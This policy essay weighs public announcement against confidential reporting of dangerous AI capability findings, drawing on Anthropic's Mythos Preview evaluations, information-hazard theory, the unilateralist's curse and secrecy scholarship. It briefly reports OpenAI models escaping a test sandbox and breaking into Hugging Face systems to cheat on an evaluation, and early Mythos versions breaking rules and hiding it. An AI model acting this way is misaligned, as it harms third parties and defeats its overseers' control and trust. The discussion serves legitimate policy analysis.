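# Announcing dangerous AI capabilities in public: help to attackers or basis for accountability

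## Dangerous capability findings and who can be told about them

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause severe harm if someone misused it, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software or helping a person make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most advanced models and a few government bodies test for such capabilities. When a test finds one, someone has to decide whom to tell and in how much detail.

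In early 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had to choose whether to tell nobody, a few people or everyone about a new model's dangerous capabilities. It gave its own staff an early version of the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 24 February. Testing showed that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks with very little human steering. Anthropic made this public on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which rated the model above all but the most skilled humans at such work. By then some partner companies had been using the model for several weeks, and Anthropic was in talks with US officials.

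### What counts as a finding

A finding is a test result or an incident showing that a particular model has a dangerous capability. A warning that AI in general is getting better at hacking is too broad to count, and an impressive score is not enough. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls a skill dangerous only when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. A model may explain uranium enrichment very well without bringing an ordinary person close to building a bomb, because that person would still need centrifuges. Testers want to measure uplift, which is how much the model improves someone's chance of completing a harmful task compared with working without it.

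The cheapest way to test for a dangerous capability is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives results on CyberGym, in which a model tries to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software from a short description of each. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 with one try per task, against 0.67 for Anthropic's previous best model. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, though. Mythos Preview solved every challenge on every attempt in Cybench, an older set of hacking puzzles, and Anthropic concluded that the test was no longer very informative.

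In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and judge what the model gives them. Over a dozen experts probed Mythos Preview on biological and chemical weapons and graded its uplift from 0 to 4. A 2 meant specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant rare insight comparable to a world-leading specialist's. The median grade was 2. Two biologists gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4.

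An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists without a weapons background 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure, then counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. Any one of these would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the 10 using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic had decided that anything under 1.8 would be notable, and Mythos Preview did not reach that threshold. The groups are small, and writing a protocol doesn't show that someone could make the virus. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, in which AI made no significant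 difference to who completed the multi-stage work.

Developers sometimes discover dangerous capabilities by accident. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. Unlike a laboratory result, an incident like this is known to others besides the developer, which affects disclosure. Hugging Face had its own evidence, more than 17,000 logged events, which it reconstructed with the help of AI.

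*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) distinguishes whether a system can do a harmful thing, how well it does it, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice. Red-teaming mostly bears on the first question, benchmarks and experiments on the second, and incident analysis on the third. The paper also describes a "capability elicitation problem", which makes negative results weak evidence, because a better prompt or an extra tool might succeed where the testers failed. For example, in outside tests of Mythos Preview, performance kept rising up to the limit on how much text the testers let the model process, so Anthropic treated the results as a lower bound. A positive result can establish that a capability exists, but usually not how strong it is.

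### Why no patch closes a capability

Software security has a settled routine for handling flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately, the maintainer writes a fix, and the details come out afterwards. Anthropic followed this routine for the individual flaws that Mythos Preview found. For example, it reported a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and described it publicly once the maintainers had patched it. For many unpatched flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. It said it would publish the specifics "after a fix is in place".

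The model's ability to find new flaws has no date by which it will be fixed. Anthropic attributes that ability to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning, so it is hard to see how anyone could remove it and keep the model useful for programming. The company can restrict access and block dangerous requests, but only for this model. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no interest in deploying them safely.

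Defenders can have a head start. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal that draws on interviews with 66 experts, adapts the disclosure process used in software security, with time to prepare taking the place of a patch. Defenders keep this time as long as hostile actors either do not know that the capability is available or cannot get a model that has it. Hostile actors can learn about the capability from a leak or a careless post. They can get access through theft of the model, an open release or a competitor's equivalent system, and falling training costs also make access easier.

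While a finding is kept secret, defenders can patch thousands of flaws or get DNA-synthesis companies to screen orders more carefully. These defenses improve gradually, so there is no point at which the work is complete and publication becomes safe. The case for secrecy can also lapse even if no one has fixed anything, because silence protects very little once attackers can get an equivalent model.

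### Four layers of information

A finding contains several kinds of information, and a developer can release some without the others, so "Should the developer disclose the finding?" is too broad a question. The examples below come from the tests of Mythos Preview.

| Layer | What it tells the reader | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Whether the model has the dangerous capability | It finds unknown software flaws and writes working attacks on them |
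| Strength | How good it is compared with people, existing tools and earlier models | It completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert over 10 hours |
| Tasks | Where the capability works and where it fails | It can attack small, weakly defended company networks; it failed against a simulated industrial system |
| Elicitation | How testers got the result, and what someone would need to reproduce it | The tools, prompts, number of attempts and surrounding software |

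If a developer announces only that a dangerous capability exists, outsiders can't easily judge how strong it is. Some sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated the cyber capabilities of Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts that they pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch had led to no catastrophe. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to resolve this dispute about strength by going through all the public evidence it could find. It would have had much less to go through if Anthropic had published only a sentence saying that the capabilities existed.

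Details about tasks help defenders decide what to protect first, but they may also help attackers decide what to try. Details about elicitation are harder to handle, because an outsider who wants to check a test needs to know how the testers ran it, and so does someone who wants to copy the result. CSIS would have developers disclose enough about methods and limitations for an audit, without instructions that enable misuse. Under that standard, developers could probably disclose the time and tools that testers gave a model, but not the exact prompts that worked. A statement about a model's strength can also reveal something about elicitation. When Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview needed minimal human steering, it was describing strength, but readers also learned that the result didn't depend on a rare trick.

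### Audiences and routes

Six audiences matter: the public, legislators, specialist agencies, defenders, rival developers and attackers.

Members of the public vote and buy the products, and some are journalists or scientists who can spot a bad test, but they can't patch an operating system. Legislators can change the rules, but a vague warning is of little use to them. In an interview quoted in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, US Representative Ted Lieu said it wasn't enough to hear that people were scared of advanced models: "I would need something beyond that to do legislation". He wanted to know what threat or harm a law was supposed to stop. Specialist agencies, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), can verify a finding, order tests of similar models and warn allied governments. Defenders are those who can reduce the damage, such as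 software maintainers, power grid operators, cloud providers and DNA-synthesis companies.

Rival developers can check whether their own models have the same capability, so the 2024 proposal counts AI companies among the defenders. But they also learn what a competitor has built. No responsible developer means to inform attackers, but attackers can read whatever is made public and sometimes steal what isn't. Governments can be both defenders and attackers, since a state that receives a finding about cyberattacks may want to use the capability itself. The proposal suggests that the US government credibly signal to other countries that it doesn't intend to use the capability this way.

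A finding can be disclosed in three ways. A public announcement reaches all six audiences at once, so it can't inform the public without also informing attackers. A confidential channel lets the finder tell a government body without publishing. In the proposal from June 2024, less than two years before Mythos Preview, the finder reports to a government coordinator, which sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to the agencies and companies able to act. In its example, an AI company discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, the coordinator tells CISA, and CISA verifies the result.

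Tiered disclosure gives different audiences different amounts of detail about the same finding. Anthropic did this with a risk report on Mythos Preview. The public version has redactions, while technical staff can read the full text and the company planned to show it to some external reviewers. Everyone who sees the hidden passages is asked whether hiding them was appropriate.

Developers can also use several of these routes in turn, so they have to decide when to use each one. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants developers to share early signs of a high-impact capability as soon as they identify them and before they deploy the model. Waiting can do harm even when the finding turns out to be mild. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published papers in which its unreleased models had found a new method of attacking mathematical problems that underlie two encryption standards designed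 to withstand quantum computers. It had also shared the findings with outside cryptographers and the US government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. The method posed no practical threat to systems in use, but for weeks speculation had grown that it might. Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, saw "little reason to keep it secret for so long".

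### System cards and capability thresholds

Developers usually announce findings in a system card, the document they publish with a model to report its capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. The card for Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long and includes findings on weapons-related biology, hacking, and occasions when early versions of the model broke rules and tried to hide it. It was the first card Anthropic published for a model it was not putting on general sale. The company also writes periodic Risk Reports, which assess all its models and safeguards together, while a system card covers one new model and how it changes that assessment.

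A capability threshold is a level of capability that a developer or government defines in advance and that triggers extra safeguards when a model reaches it. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2, a separate threshold, covers novel weapons that could do far more harm than COVID-19. By reporting that a model has reached a threshold, a developer can tell readers that a capability exists and roughly how strong it is without disclosing the tasks or methods. Readers can look up what the threshold means unless it is secret, as it is for cyber capability under US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026.

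Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes judgment. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview passes CB-1, and applied the associated safeguards anyway. It judged that the model does not reach CB-2, but conceded that many existing models already would if "significant help" were read very literally. Thresholds also don't cover every important risk. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release largely because of its hacking skill, and said that its threshold policy had not required this.

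### Three positions

People who think about these choices fall roughly into three camps:

- Findings should stay in confidential channels at least until defenders have had time to prepare, which is the aim of *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*.
- Developers should announce dangerous capabilities publicly, close to the moment they notice them, as Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy urges in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*.
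- Developers should tell everyone that a capability exists and give the more sensitive details only to those who need them to check the claim or defend against misuse.

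## The case for keeping findings from the public

The case for confidentiality starts from the claim that a public warning about a dangerous capability gives attackers something they can use immediately, but gives most other readers very little they can act on. Philosophers and biosecurity researchers developed most of this argument, usually in relation to viruses, years before any developer had to decide what to announce about an AI model.

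### How true information can do harm

The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper is about knowledge in general, but four of the types of hazard it describes fit the four layers of a finding (existence, strength, tasks and elicitation) fairly well.

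An idea hazard arises when a general idea creates risk even without detailed instructions. The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, for example, may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Even demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it and succeed. So once a company announces that its model finds unknown software flaws and writes working attacks, anyone with a comparable model, including a rival developer, knows that trying to do the same could succeed.

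An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent idea, even one that is already public. Public statements about how capable a model is create this hazard. Many models can help a little with many crimes, but when someone announces that one model outperforms nearly all human experts at one kind of attack, would-be attackers learn which model and which attack to try first.

Template hazards come from examples that people can copy without having them spelled out, such as the way a successful firm organises its work. The match with the task layer is the loosest of the four. Still, an account of a model working through a simulated company network shows how an attacker might divide the work between person and machine, even if the developer removes every command.

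A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. For an AI finding, the hazardous data is the material used to elicit the capability, such as the exact prompts.

Hardly anyone wants developers to publish working prompts, so the dispute is mostly about the hazards of spreading ideas and drawing attention to them. Even a one-sentence announcement can create these hazards. Bostrom did not recommend secrecy, however. He listed the harms without weighing them against the benefits, so his list alone does not justify a policy of silence. He also thought that in many cases people should go ahead as though the hazard did not exist.

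### What attackers learn from a warning

The case for secrecy begins with the attacker's difficulty in choosing a method. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary, in Bostrom's words, "faces a vast search task". Most methods fail or need skills the attacker doesn't have, and each attempt costs money and risks arrest. A good hint about where to look spares the attacker much of that expense and risk. Bostrom's example is a society that talks mainly about defending itself against viral attacks, which may signal to an adversary that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. Defenders' conclusions become more useful to an enemy as defenders get better at identifying their own worst weaknesses.

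Claims that AI can do something terrible are common, and an attacker has good reason to ignore most of them. A developer's finding is more believable, and so a more useful pointer for attackers, because specialists with full access to the model have tested it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a historical parallel in which Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, and Japan took this as a sign that they thought such weapons useful and began its own programme. The paper also says that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start one.

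Press coverage can draw attackers' attention to an obscure technical result. Kevin Esvelt's *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) discusses a team that had assembled horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from commercially made DNA. Specialists in synthetic biology already knew this was possible. Esvelt thinks most other people would never have made the connection if news articles hadn't spelled it out. The same could happen with a system card, because attackers may well read headlines about a 240-page document that few of them would read.

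A developer that stays silent this month can still publish next month, but it can't take back an announcement. Esvelt writes that "it takes just one well-meaning scientist to irretrievably release" a hazard of this kind. Lewis and colleagues add that uncertainty about how bad a hazard is should usually make people more careful, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. This is a good argument for a short delay but a weaker one for a long delay, because silence has irreversible effects too. If a warning would have prevented an attack, publishing it afterwards doesn't help the victims.

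No patch exists for a capability, so most readers of an announcement can do nothing to protect themselves, and a developer can privately tell many of the defenders who can act. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing about biology on the Effective Altruism Forum, point out that telling one key researcher sometimes brings almost all the benefit of sharing an idea while avoiding most of the risk. If the same is true of AI capabilities, announcing them publicly helps attackers a lot while adding little for defenders beyond what private disclosure provides.

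The argument that defenders can be warned privately is more convincing for biology than for hacking. Nearly every organisation runs software that attackers could target, and no private list will reach all the schools and small firms that need to install updates promptly.

Trying to hide an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable, and Lewis and colleagues think that trying to suppress information late, after a public row about it, can be worse than doing nothing. Supporters of confidentiality therefore want people to decide early whether to keep a finding confidential. Esvelt proposes that independent experts review the riskiest virology experiments in confidence before anyone carries them out. The equivalent for AI would be to decide, before running a dangerous-capability test, who will learn the result.

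### Why biology looks worse than hacking

In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Esvelt (2021) said that, as far as anyone knew, no actors had access to a credible pandemic-class weapon, but that thousands were likely to acquire one in the near future. An attacker would need to know of a virus that would cause a new pandemic and have a way to get a sample. On this view, scientists who identified such a virus in order to prepare for it would be contributing to proliferation, because they would supply the missing knowledge to everyone who could get a sample.

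A finding that a model can help with biological work reveals much less than the name of a virus, but it is somewhat similar because it tells people that something they lacked is now available. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (November 2022), Esvelt forecast that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled individuals would be able to get the information needed to cause a pandemic single-handedly. This is one researcher's projection from trends in biotechnology, and nobody has a count to check it against.

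A biological attack, like a cyberattack, requires only a few attackers. Lewis and colleagues note that one person can exploit a flaw in banking software, while nuclear weapons are out of reach for anyone but a large state, even with perfect knowledge. But one person could do more damage with biology, because a pathogen that spreads from person to person keeps doing harm without further effort from whoever released it. An announcement that inspired a single competent attacker could therefore lead to a catastrophe.

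Defence is also slower in biology than in software, because there is no way to protect millions of people at once as a maintainer can by sending a fix to millions of machines. Esvelt told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its first sequencing. The most ambitious vaccine programmes aim to have a new vaccine working and approved in 100 days, which would be too late for most of those people, and he expects a deliberate release to spread faster than a natural one. Even a good vaccine may fail against a modified virus. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a mousepox virus they had modified killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary form.

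Screening is the closest equivalent to a patch. DNA-synthesis companies check orders for dangerous sequences. In 2018 this was voluntary, and Esvelt estimated that companies making up about 20% of the market did no screening. His plan to make it universal involved an international network of servers and a subsidy of roughly $500 million a year.

Esvelt doesn't want secrecy in every case, and his work on gene drives offers a test for when it makes sense. He helped develop these drives, which spread an engineered change through a wild population, and he and his colleagues published the idea after consulting experts from several fields. The experts agreed that a gene drive would be hard to misuse, because it spreads slowly over generations, sequencing can easily detect it, and another gene drive can overwrite it. They also agreed that people deserve a say in changes to ecosystems they share.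 By this test, many hacking capabilities look more like gene drives than like pandemic viruses, because even when an intrusion does terrible damage, defenders can often find it and rebuild what they lost.

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, writes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) that cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, and that companies and governments already have ways to share information about them, at least at the unclassified level. Biological attacks are rare, she adds, and no established channel connects AI companies with the officials who track the threat. Much of what those officials know about who is seeking biological weapons is highly classified. A company may therefore be unable to tell how hazardous its own finding is.

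The contrast between biology and hacking is easy to overstate. Laboratory work is hard for attackers too. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, concluded that making such viruses would remain technically challenging even after publication, which would limit some kinds of attacker. The laboratory trial that CSIS cites, which used models from mid-2025, suggests the same. Someone with access to a capable hacking model, by contrast, can use it right away. At present, a public finding about hacking may therefore lead to an attack sooner than one about biology, even if the worst outcome is less severe.

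The other reason is that secrecy can delay the defence it is supposed to protect. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence on the grounds that no antitoxin against it existed, which is much like withholding a software flaw because no patch exists. According to Lewis and colleagues, this severely restricted the number of groups that could work on a countermeasure. When other laboratories finally received samples, their results contradicted the claims that the toxin was new and that it resisted existing antitoxins, so withholding the sequence had helped to prolong a mistaken alarm.

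### Capabilities that users could discover for themselves

Lewis and colleagues argue that keeping a finding secret can help even when any user could discover the capability by trying the model, depending on who the attackers are. If they are few and highly sophisticated, they probably know already or will soon find out, so defenders may as well have the information too. But when there are many unskilled attackers, publication helps the large number who would never discover even an easily found insight on their own.

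Silence about a model's hacking ability will do little to hold back a foreign intelligence service, but it might hold back some of the far larger number of petty criminals who also hack. Esvelt goes further, arguing that even repeating public information does some damage because each citation makes dangerous details a little easier to find. He deliberately gave no source when he wrote that the genetic blueprints of deadly viruses are available online.

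The objection also depends on who can use the model. Ordinary users could not discover Mythos Preview's capabilities by accident while Anthropic restricted access to it, but they can once an equivalent model is on sale. Secrecy also does little when a capability is already widely known. After Mythos Preview and the break-in at Hugging Face, hardly any would-be hacker still needs to learn that AI models can hack, but a new capability in biology could still be news to attackers.

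### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that eight parties hold a finding that would do more harm than good if published. They might be the developer, a government institute, two outside testing firms and four partner companies. All of them mean well, but each decides alone and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all eight judge correctly is 0.9^8, or about 43%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 57%.

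When several people hold a dangerous finding, any one of them can release it by mistake, a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If each of N holders independently errs with probability p, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In the paper's model, each holder perceives the true value of an action plus a random error, and acts if the result looks positive. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, each holder has about a 16% chance of getting it wrong, and with four holders the chance of a mistaken release is about half.

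Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The holders' average judgement may be quite accurate, but the most optimistic holder decides whether the finding is published. Over-cautious holders can't block publication that would do good, because they can't stop someone else from publishing.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a real example. Until the late 1970s, people thought that only four governments knew the mechanism, and each had decided not to reveal it. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it. They believed that undermining nuclear secrecy was worth the help it might give to countries seeking the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it is too early to say whether the magazine was wrong. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) raised the same worry about biology, where work that 99 scientists in 100 would leave alone could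 still happen if one pursued it.

The calculation assumes that the holders judge independently, but they read the same test results and talk to each other. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admit in a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that real agents are likely to have overlapping information. If all eight holders always reached the same conclusion, the risk would be 10%, the same as with one holder. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the holders share a single judgement half the time and judge separately the other half.

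| Holders of the finding | Chance that at least one wrongly publishes, if they judge independently | The same chance, if they share one judgement half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 22% |
| 8 | 57% | 33% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |

The objection considerably lowers the estimated chance of a mistaken release but doesn't eliminate the problem. Eight holders who partly share their judgement are still about three times as likely as one holder to publish by mistake, and adding another holder never makes a mistaken release less likely. The 10% error rate is itself an assumption, and changing it would change every figure in the table. Shared evidence is also a problem for supporters of confidentiality, because if all eight holders are wrong for the same reason, they won't discover it by consulting each other.

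Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each holder of a finding should set a higher bar for acting as the number of holders grows, or else defer to the group and "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. Deferring to a group is harder when the action is disclosure, because a holder may have to reveal the finding to ask what others think. A confidential channel lets holders compare their judgements without publishing anything.

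Hersman proposes such a channel, which she calls an AI Threat Fusion Center. Companies would report capability findings and signs of misuse to it, and government would share classified intelligence about threats in return. The center would run classified tests of models and assess the hazards of releasing particular data. Firewalls would stop officials from using the reports to punish the companies that sent them. She also sees a need for legal protection, because a company that passes on a weapons-related finding can face civil or criminal penalties under export-control law, which makes it safer to tell nobody. She doesn't argue that companies should stop informing the public.

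The design of a channel matters because the unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as the same problem in reverse. If publication needs the consent of all eight holders, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that someone blocks a beneficial publication is again 57%. If one body decides for the group, no single holder can publish or block alone, but the body's mistakes apply to everyone.

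Bostrom and colleagues concede that history also poses a problem for the argument, since much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who acted against the wishes of their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to object to the whole idea. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scientists today may be less deferential than they once were.

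The hardest case for Bostrom and colleagues is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues who had clearance presumably thought the papers should stay secret, so a vote among them would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the papers released. But outsiders can't judge a secret they haven't seen, and showing it to them would disclose it. The 2013 version of the paper proposes that insiders imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret. For a dangerous AI capability, the developer and a few officials would then have to guess what the public would want to know.

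## The case for announcing findings to the public

When only a developer and a few officials know about a dangerous capability, they have to guess what the public would want to know, and nobody else knows enough to correct them. Supporters of public announcements think this lack of correction does more harm than the hints an announcement gives attackers. Much of their case is about accountability, a word people often use loosely to mean openness or good behaviour.

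### What accountability requires

The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability narrowly as a relationship between an actor, such as a company or an official, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as bad publicity. Consequences do not have to follow, but Bovens thinks that if they are not possible, the actor is just handing over information.

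Publishing a finding doesn't make a developer accountable by this definition either. Bovens calls openness only a prerequisite for accountability, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise a public document. A system card doesn't oblige a company to appear before a committee, but it gives legislators, courts and journalists findings to ask about.

### How a confidential report can fail

Suppose a company discovers partway through training that its model can break into the software that runs power grids, and it tells only one government agency. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, can then fail at every step.

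To be accountable, the company must first be required to give an account. If reporting is voluntary, it can choose which findings to send and when. It must also justify its conduct, but a report on what the model can do may not cover why the company kept training it or how well the company protects it from theft.

The agency also has to ask good questions, which is hard when everything it knows comes from the company. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require developers of advanced models to report to it. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, responded by suggesting ways to check and improve those reports. It proposed that officials interview employees from several teams each quarter, and that employees have a protected or anonymous way to warn that their employer's reports are misleading. It also proposed that companies report sudden gains in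 capability within five days if these had imminent implications for national defence. These measures would strengthen confidential reporting without making anything public.

These measures would do less for judgement and consequences. Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum to which public bodies answer (political, legal, administrative, professional and social), and they tend to want different information and apply different standards. A cyber agency may be satisfied once someone has warned the grid operators, and never ask whether the company broke a promise to its customers or whether a new law should cover the next model. It may also lack the power to penalise anyone. Ombudsmen often lack that power too, but they can expose a failure and leave parliament to press the minister, which an agency that has promised confidentiality can't easily do.

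The agency is also accountable for how it handles the report. If it ignores the report and an attack follows, a legislator who never heard of the report can't ask why the agency didn't act.

### Reasons for telling people outside government

One argument is that people exposed to a risk have a claim to know about it. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) gives a version based on human rights, arguing that people need information to make their own choices and that in modern societies governments hold some of it, so people have a right to some of what governments know. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights applied a right of this kind when it ruled that a Belgrade organisation was entitled to classified information from Serbia's intelligence agency.

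The article also argues that the same right allows some secrecy. People disagree about what they need to know, so a legislature has to decide what officials must release and, in doing so, what they may keep secret. The argument therefore supports telling people something about a dangerous capability, but doesn't establish how much. It also deals with information that governments hold, so it applies to a company's finding only after the company has reported it. And someone at risk might reasonably prefer silence if an announcement made an attack more likely.

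A more practical argument is that there are too many defenders to warn privately, because a warning sent to most of them would leak. If 500 organisations each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be over 99%. A warning shared that widely is nearly public, but defenders who aren't on the list may be the last to hear it.

The argument is weaker for biology. Even Transformer, which argues for openness, says a finding about new routes to biological weapons should reach "biosecurity experts and government officials immediately", and a confidential channel could do that.

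Supporters of announcements also worry that the agency receiving a finding may want the capability for its own operations. The United States handles a similar conflict over individual software flaws through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Intelligence agencies can use an unknown flaw to spy on foreign targets, but the same flaw leaves American companies and hospitals open to attack. Under rules the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of such a flaw submits it to a board of officials from several departments. The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations against the danger to everyone who uses the software. It then decides whether the government will tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret, and reconsiders secret flaws every year. The National Security Agency, which exploits such flaws, acts as the board's secretariat.

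Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before it lost control of the tool it had built to exploit it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used the tool to cripple computers in British hospitals and many other organisations that hadn't installed the fix.

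Officials would face the same conflict over an AI capability, but no patch would end it. The 2017 rules cover individual flaws, not a model's general skill at finding them. An agency that wanted to use that skill would have a reason to stay quiet for as long as its adversaries lacked it. This motive doesn't establish that any agency has suppressed an AI finding.

The remaining argument is that if only a few executives and officials know what the strongest models can do, they can make plans that nobody else can oppose. Announcing a finding leaves them in control of the model, but it lets other people object before the plans are settled.

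### Deep and shallow secrets

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a general version of this problem in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Citizens can't hold officials to account for policies they don't know about, yet some policies that citizens want would fail if they were public. Officials can't ask for consent to a particular secret without giving it away. Thompson argues that a secret is legitimate only if citizens and their representatives can openly discuss whether officials should keep it, which they can do without learning what it contains.

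The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) discusses a state planning a surprise raid on a local mafia. Announcing the date would ruin the raid, but that hardly makes it unjust, and the state could still defend a policy of surprise raids in public. The entry also raises the problem that nobody has settled how general the public description should be. Almost any secret looks defensible if its keeper describes it vaguely enough. A developer could announce that it sometimes withholds findings that might cause severe harm, and then withhold any finding it liked.

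*Deep Secrecy*, by the legal scholar David Pozen (2010), classifies secrets by how much outsiders know about them. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that someone is withholding information but don't know what it is, and deep if they don't know that it exists. Most secrets fall somewhere between, depending on how many people know, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they find out. The cryptographic hashes that Anthropic published for unpatched flaws make those flaws shallow secrets, because anyone can see that the company is holding something back and can ask about it later.

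People can challenge a shallow secret, one they know exists, by suing or filing a freedom-of-information request. Both require them to know roughly what they are looking for. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process became easier to challenge after officials described it publicly in 2014. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, then sued for the underlying document and obtained a redacted copy.

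Pozen defends some shallow secrets on democratic grounds, because voters can decide in advance that officials may keep certain kinds of secret and can review the results later. He doubts that voters can meaningfully consent to secrets they could never discover. The keepers of a deep secret also have little basis for believing that the public would approve, since they could test that belief only by telling more people.

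Expertise does not solve this either. Pozen imagines the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) deciding alone when to disclose information about a virus. The CDC may understand the health effects of delay better than anyone, but it has no special skill in weighing those effects against everything else people care about. The same is true of an AI company that understands its own model very well.

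He doesn't rule out deep secrets altogether. He suggests they are less objectionable when officials have clear authority, face a crisis and pursue a narrow, uncontroversial aim, and when disclosure would cause severe harm. Officials should also admit what they did afterwards, as fully and quickly as possible. A finding about a new biological capability could meet several of these conditions for a while, but it would be harder to justify never admitting that the finding existed.

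Most of Pozen's remedies don't involve publishing the secret. Officials could disclose what types of action they take, and under what authority, while withholding the details. They could consult Congress before finalizing their plans. He thinks the people who share a secret should be diverse but needn't be numerous, so telling a hostile congressional committee would do more good than telling another hundred officials who think alike.

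Pozen's article is about governments, and a private company isn't the public's agent in the way a government is. But the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the distinction in 1988 for disputes between private parties. According to Pozen, she considered deep secrets presumptively unjust because people who don't know that anything is hidden can't protect themselves.

Thompson's and Pozen's arguments only partly support public announcements. An agency could meet many of Pozen's demands by briefing a committee and publishing a yearly count of the findings it received. To justify announcing each finding promptly, supporters also need to argue that voters can't judge current policy without knowing about the finding. This is plausible for a decision on whether a company may release the model next month, but much less so for a decision on how an agency should organise its files.

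### The Smyth Report

Governments have sometimes accepted this reasoning even for weapons. In August 1945, days after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States published an official account of how it had developed the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. In the preface, the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth (1945) wrote that "the ultimate responsibility for our nation's policy rests on its citizens", who could act wisely only if they were informed. He also wrote, in a passage the University of Utah reproduces, that questions about the weapon's implications "should be debated by the people". Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of the wartime research effort, had told the Secretary of War in September 1944 that releasing information would be essential once atomic weapons had been used, according to a letter quoted by the Department of Energy.

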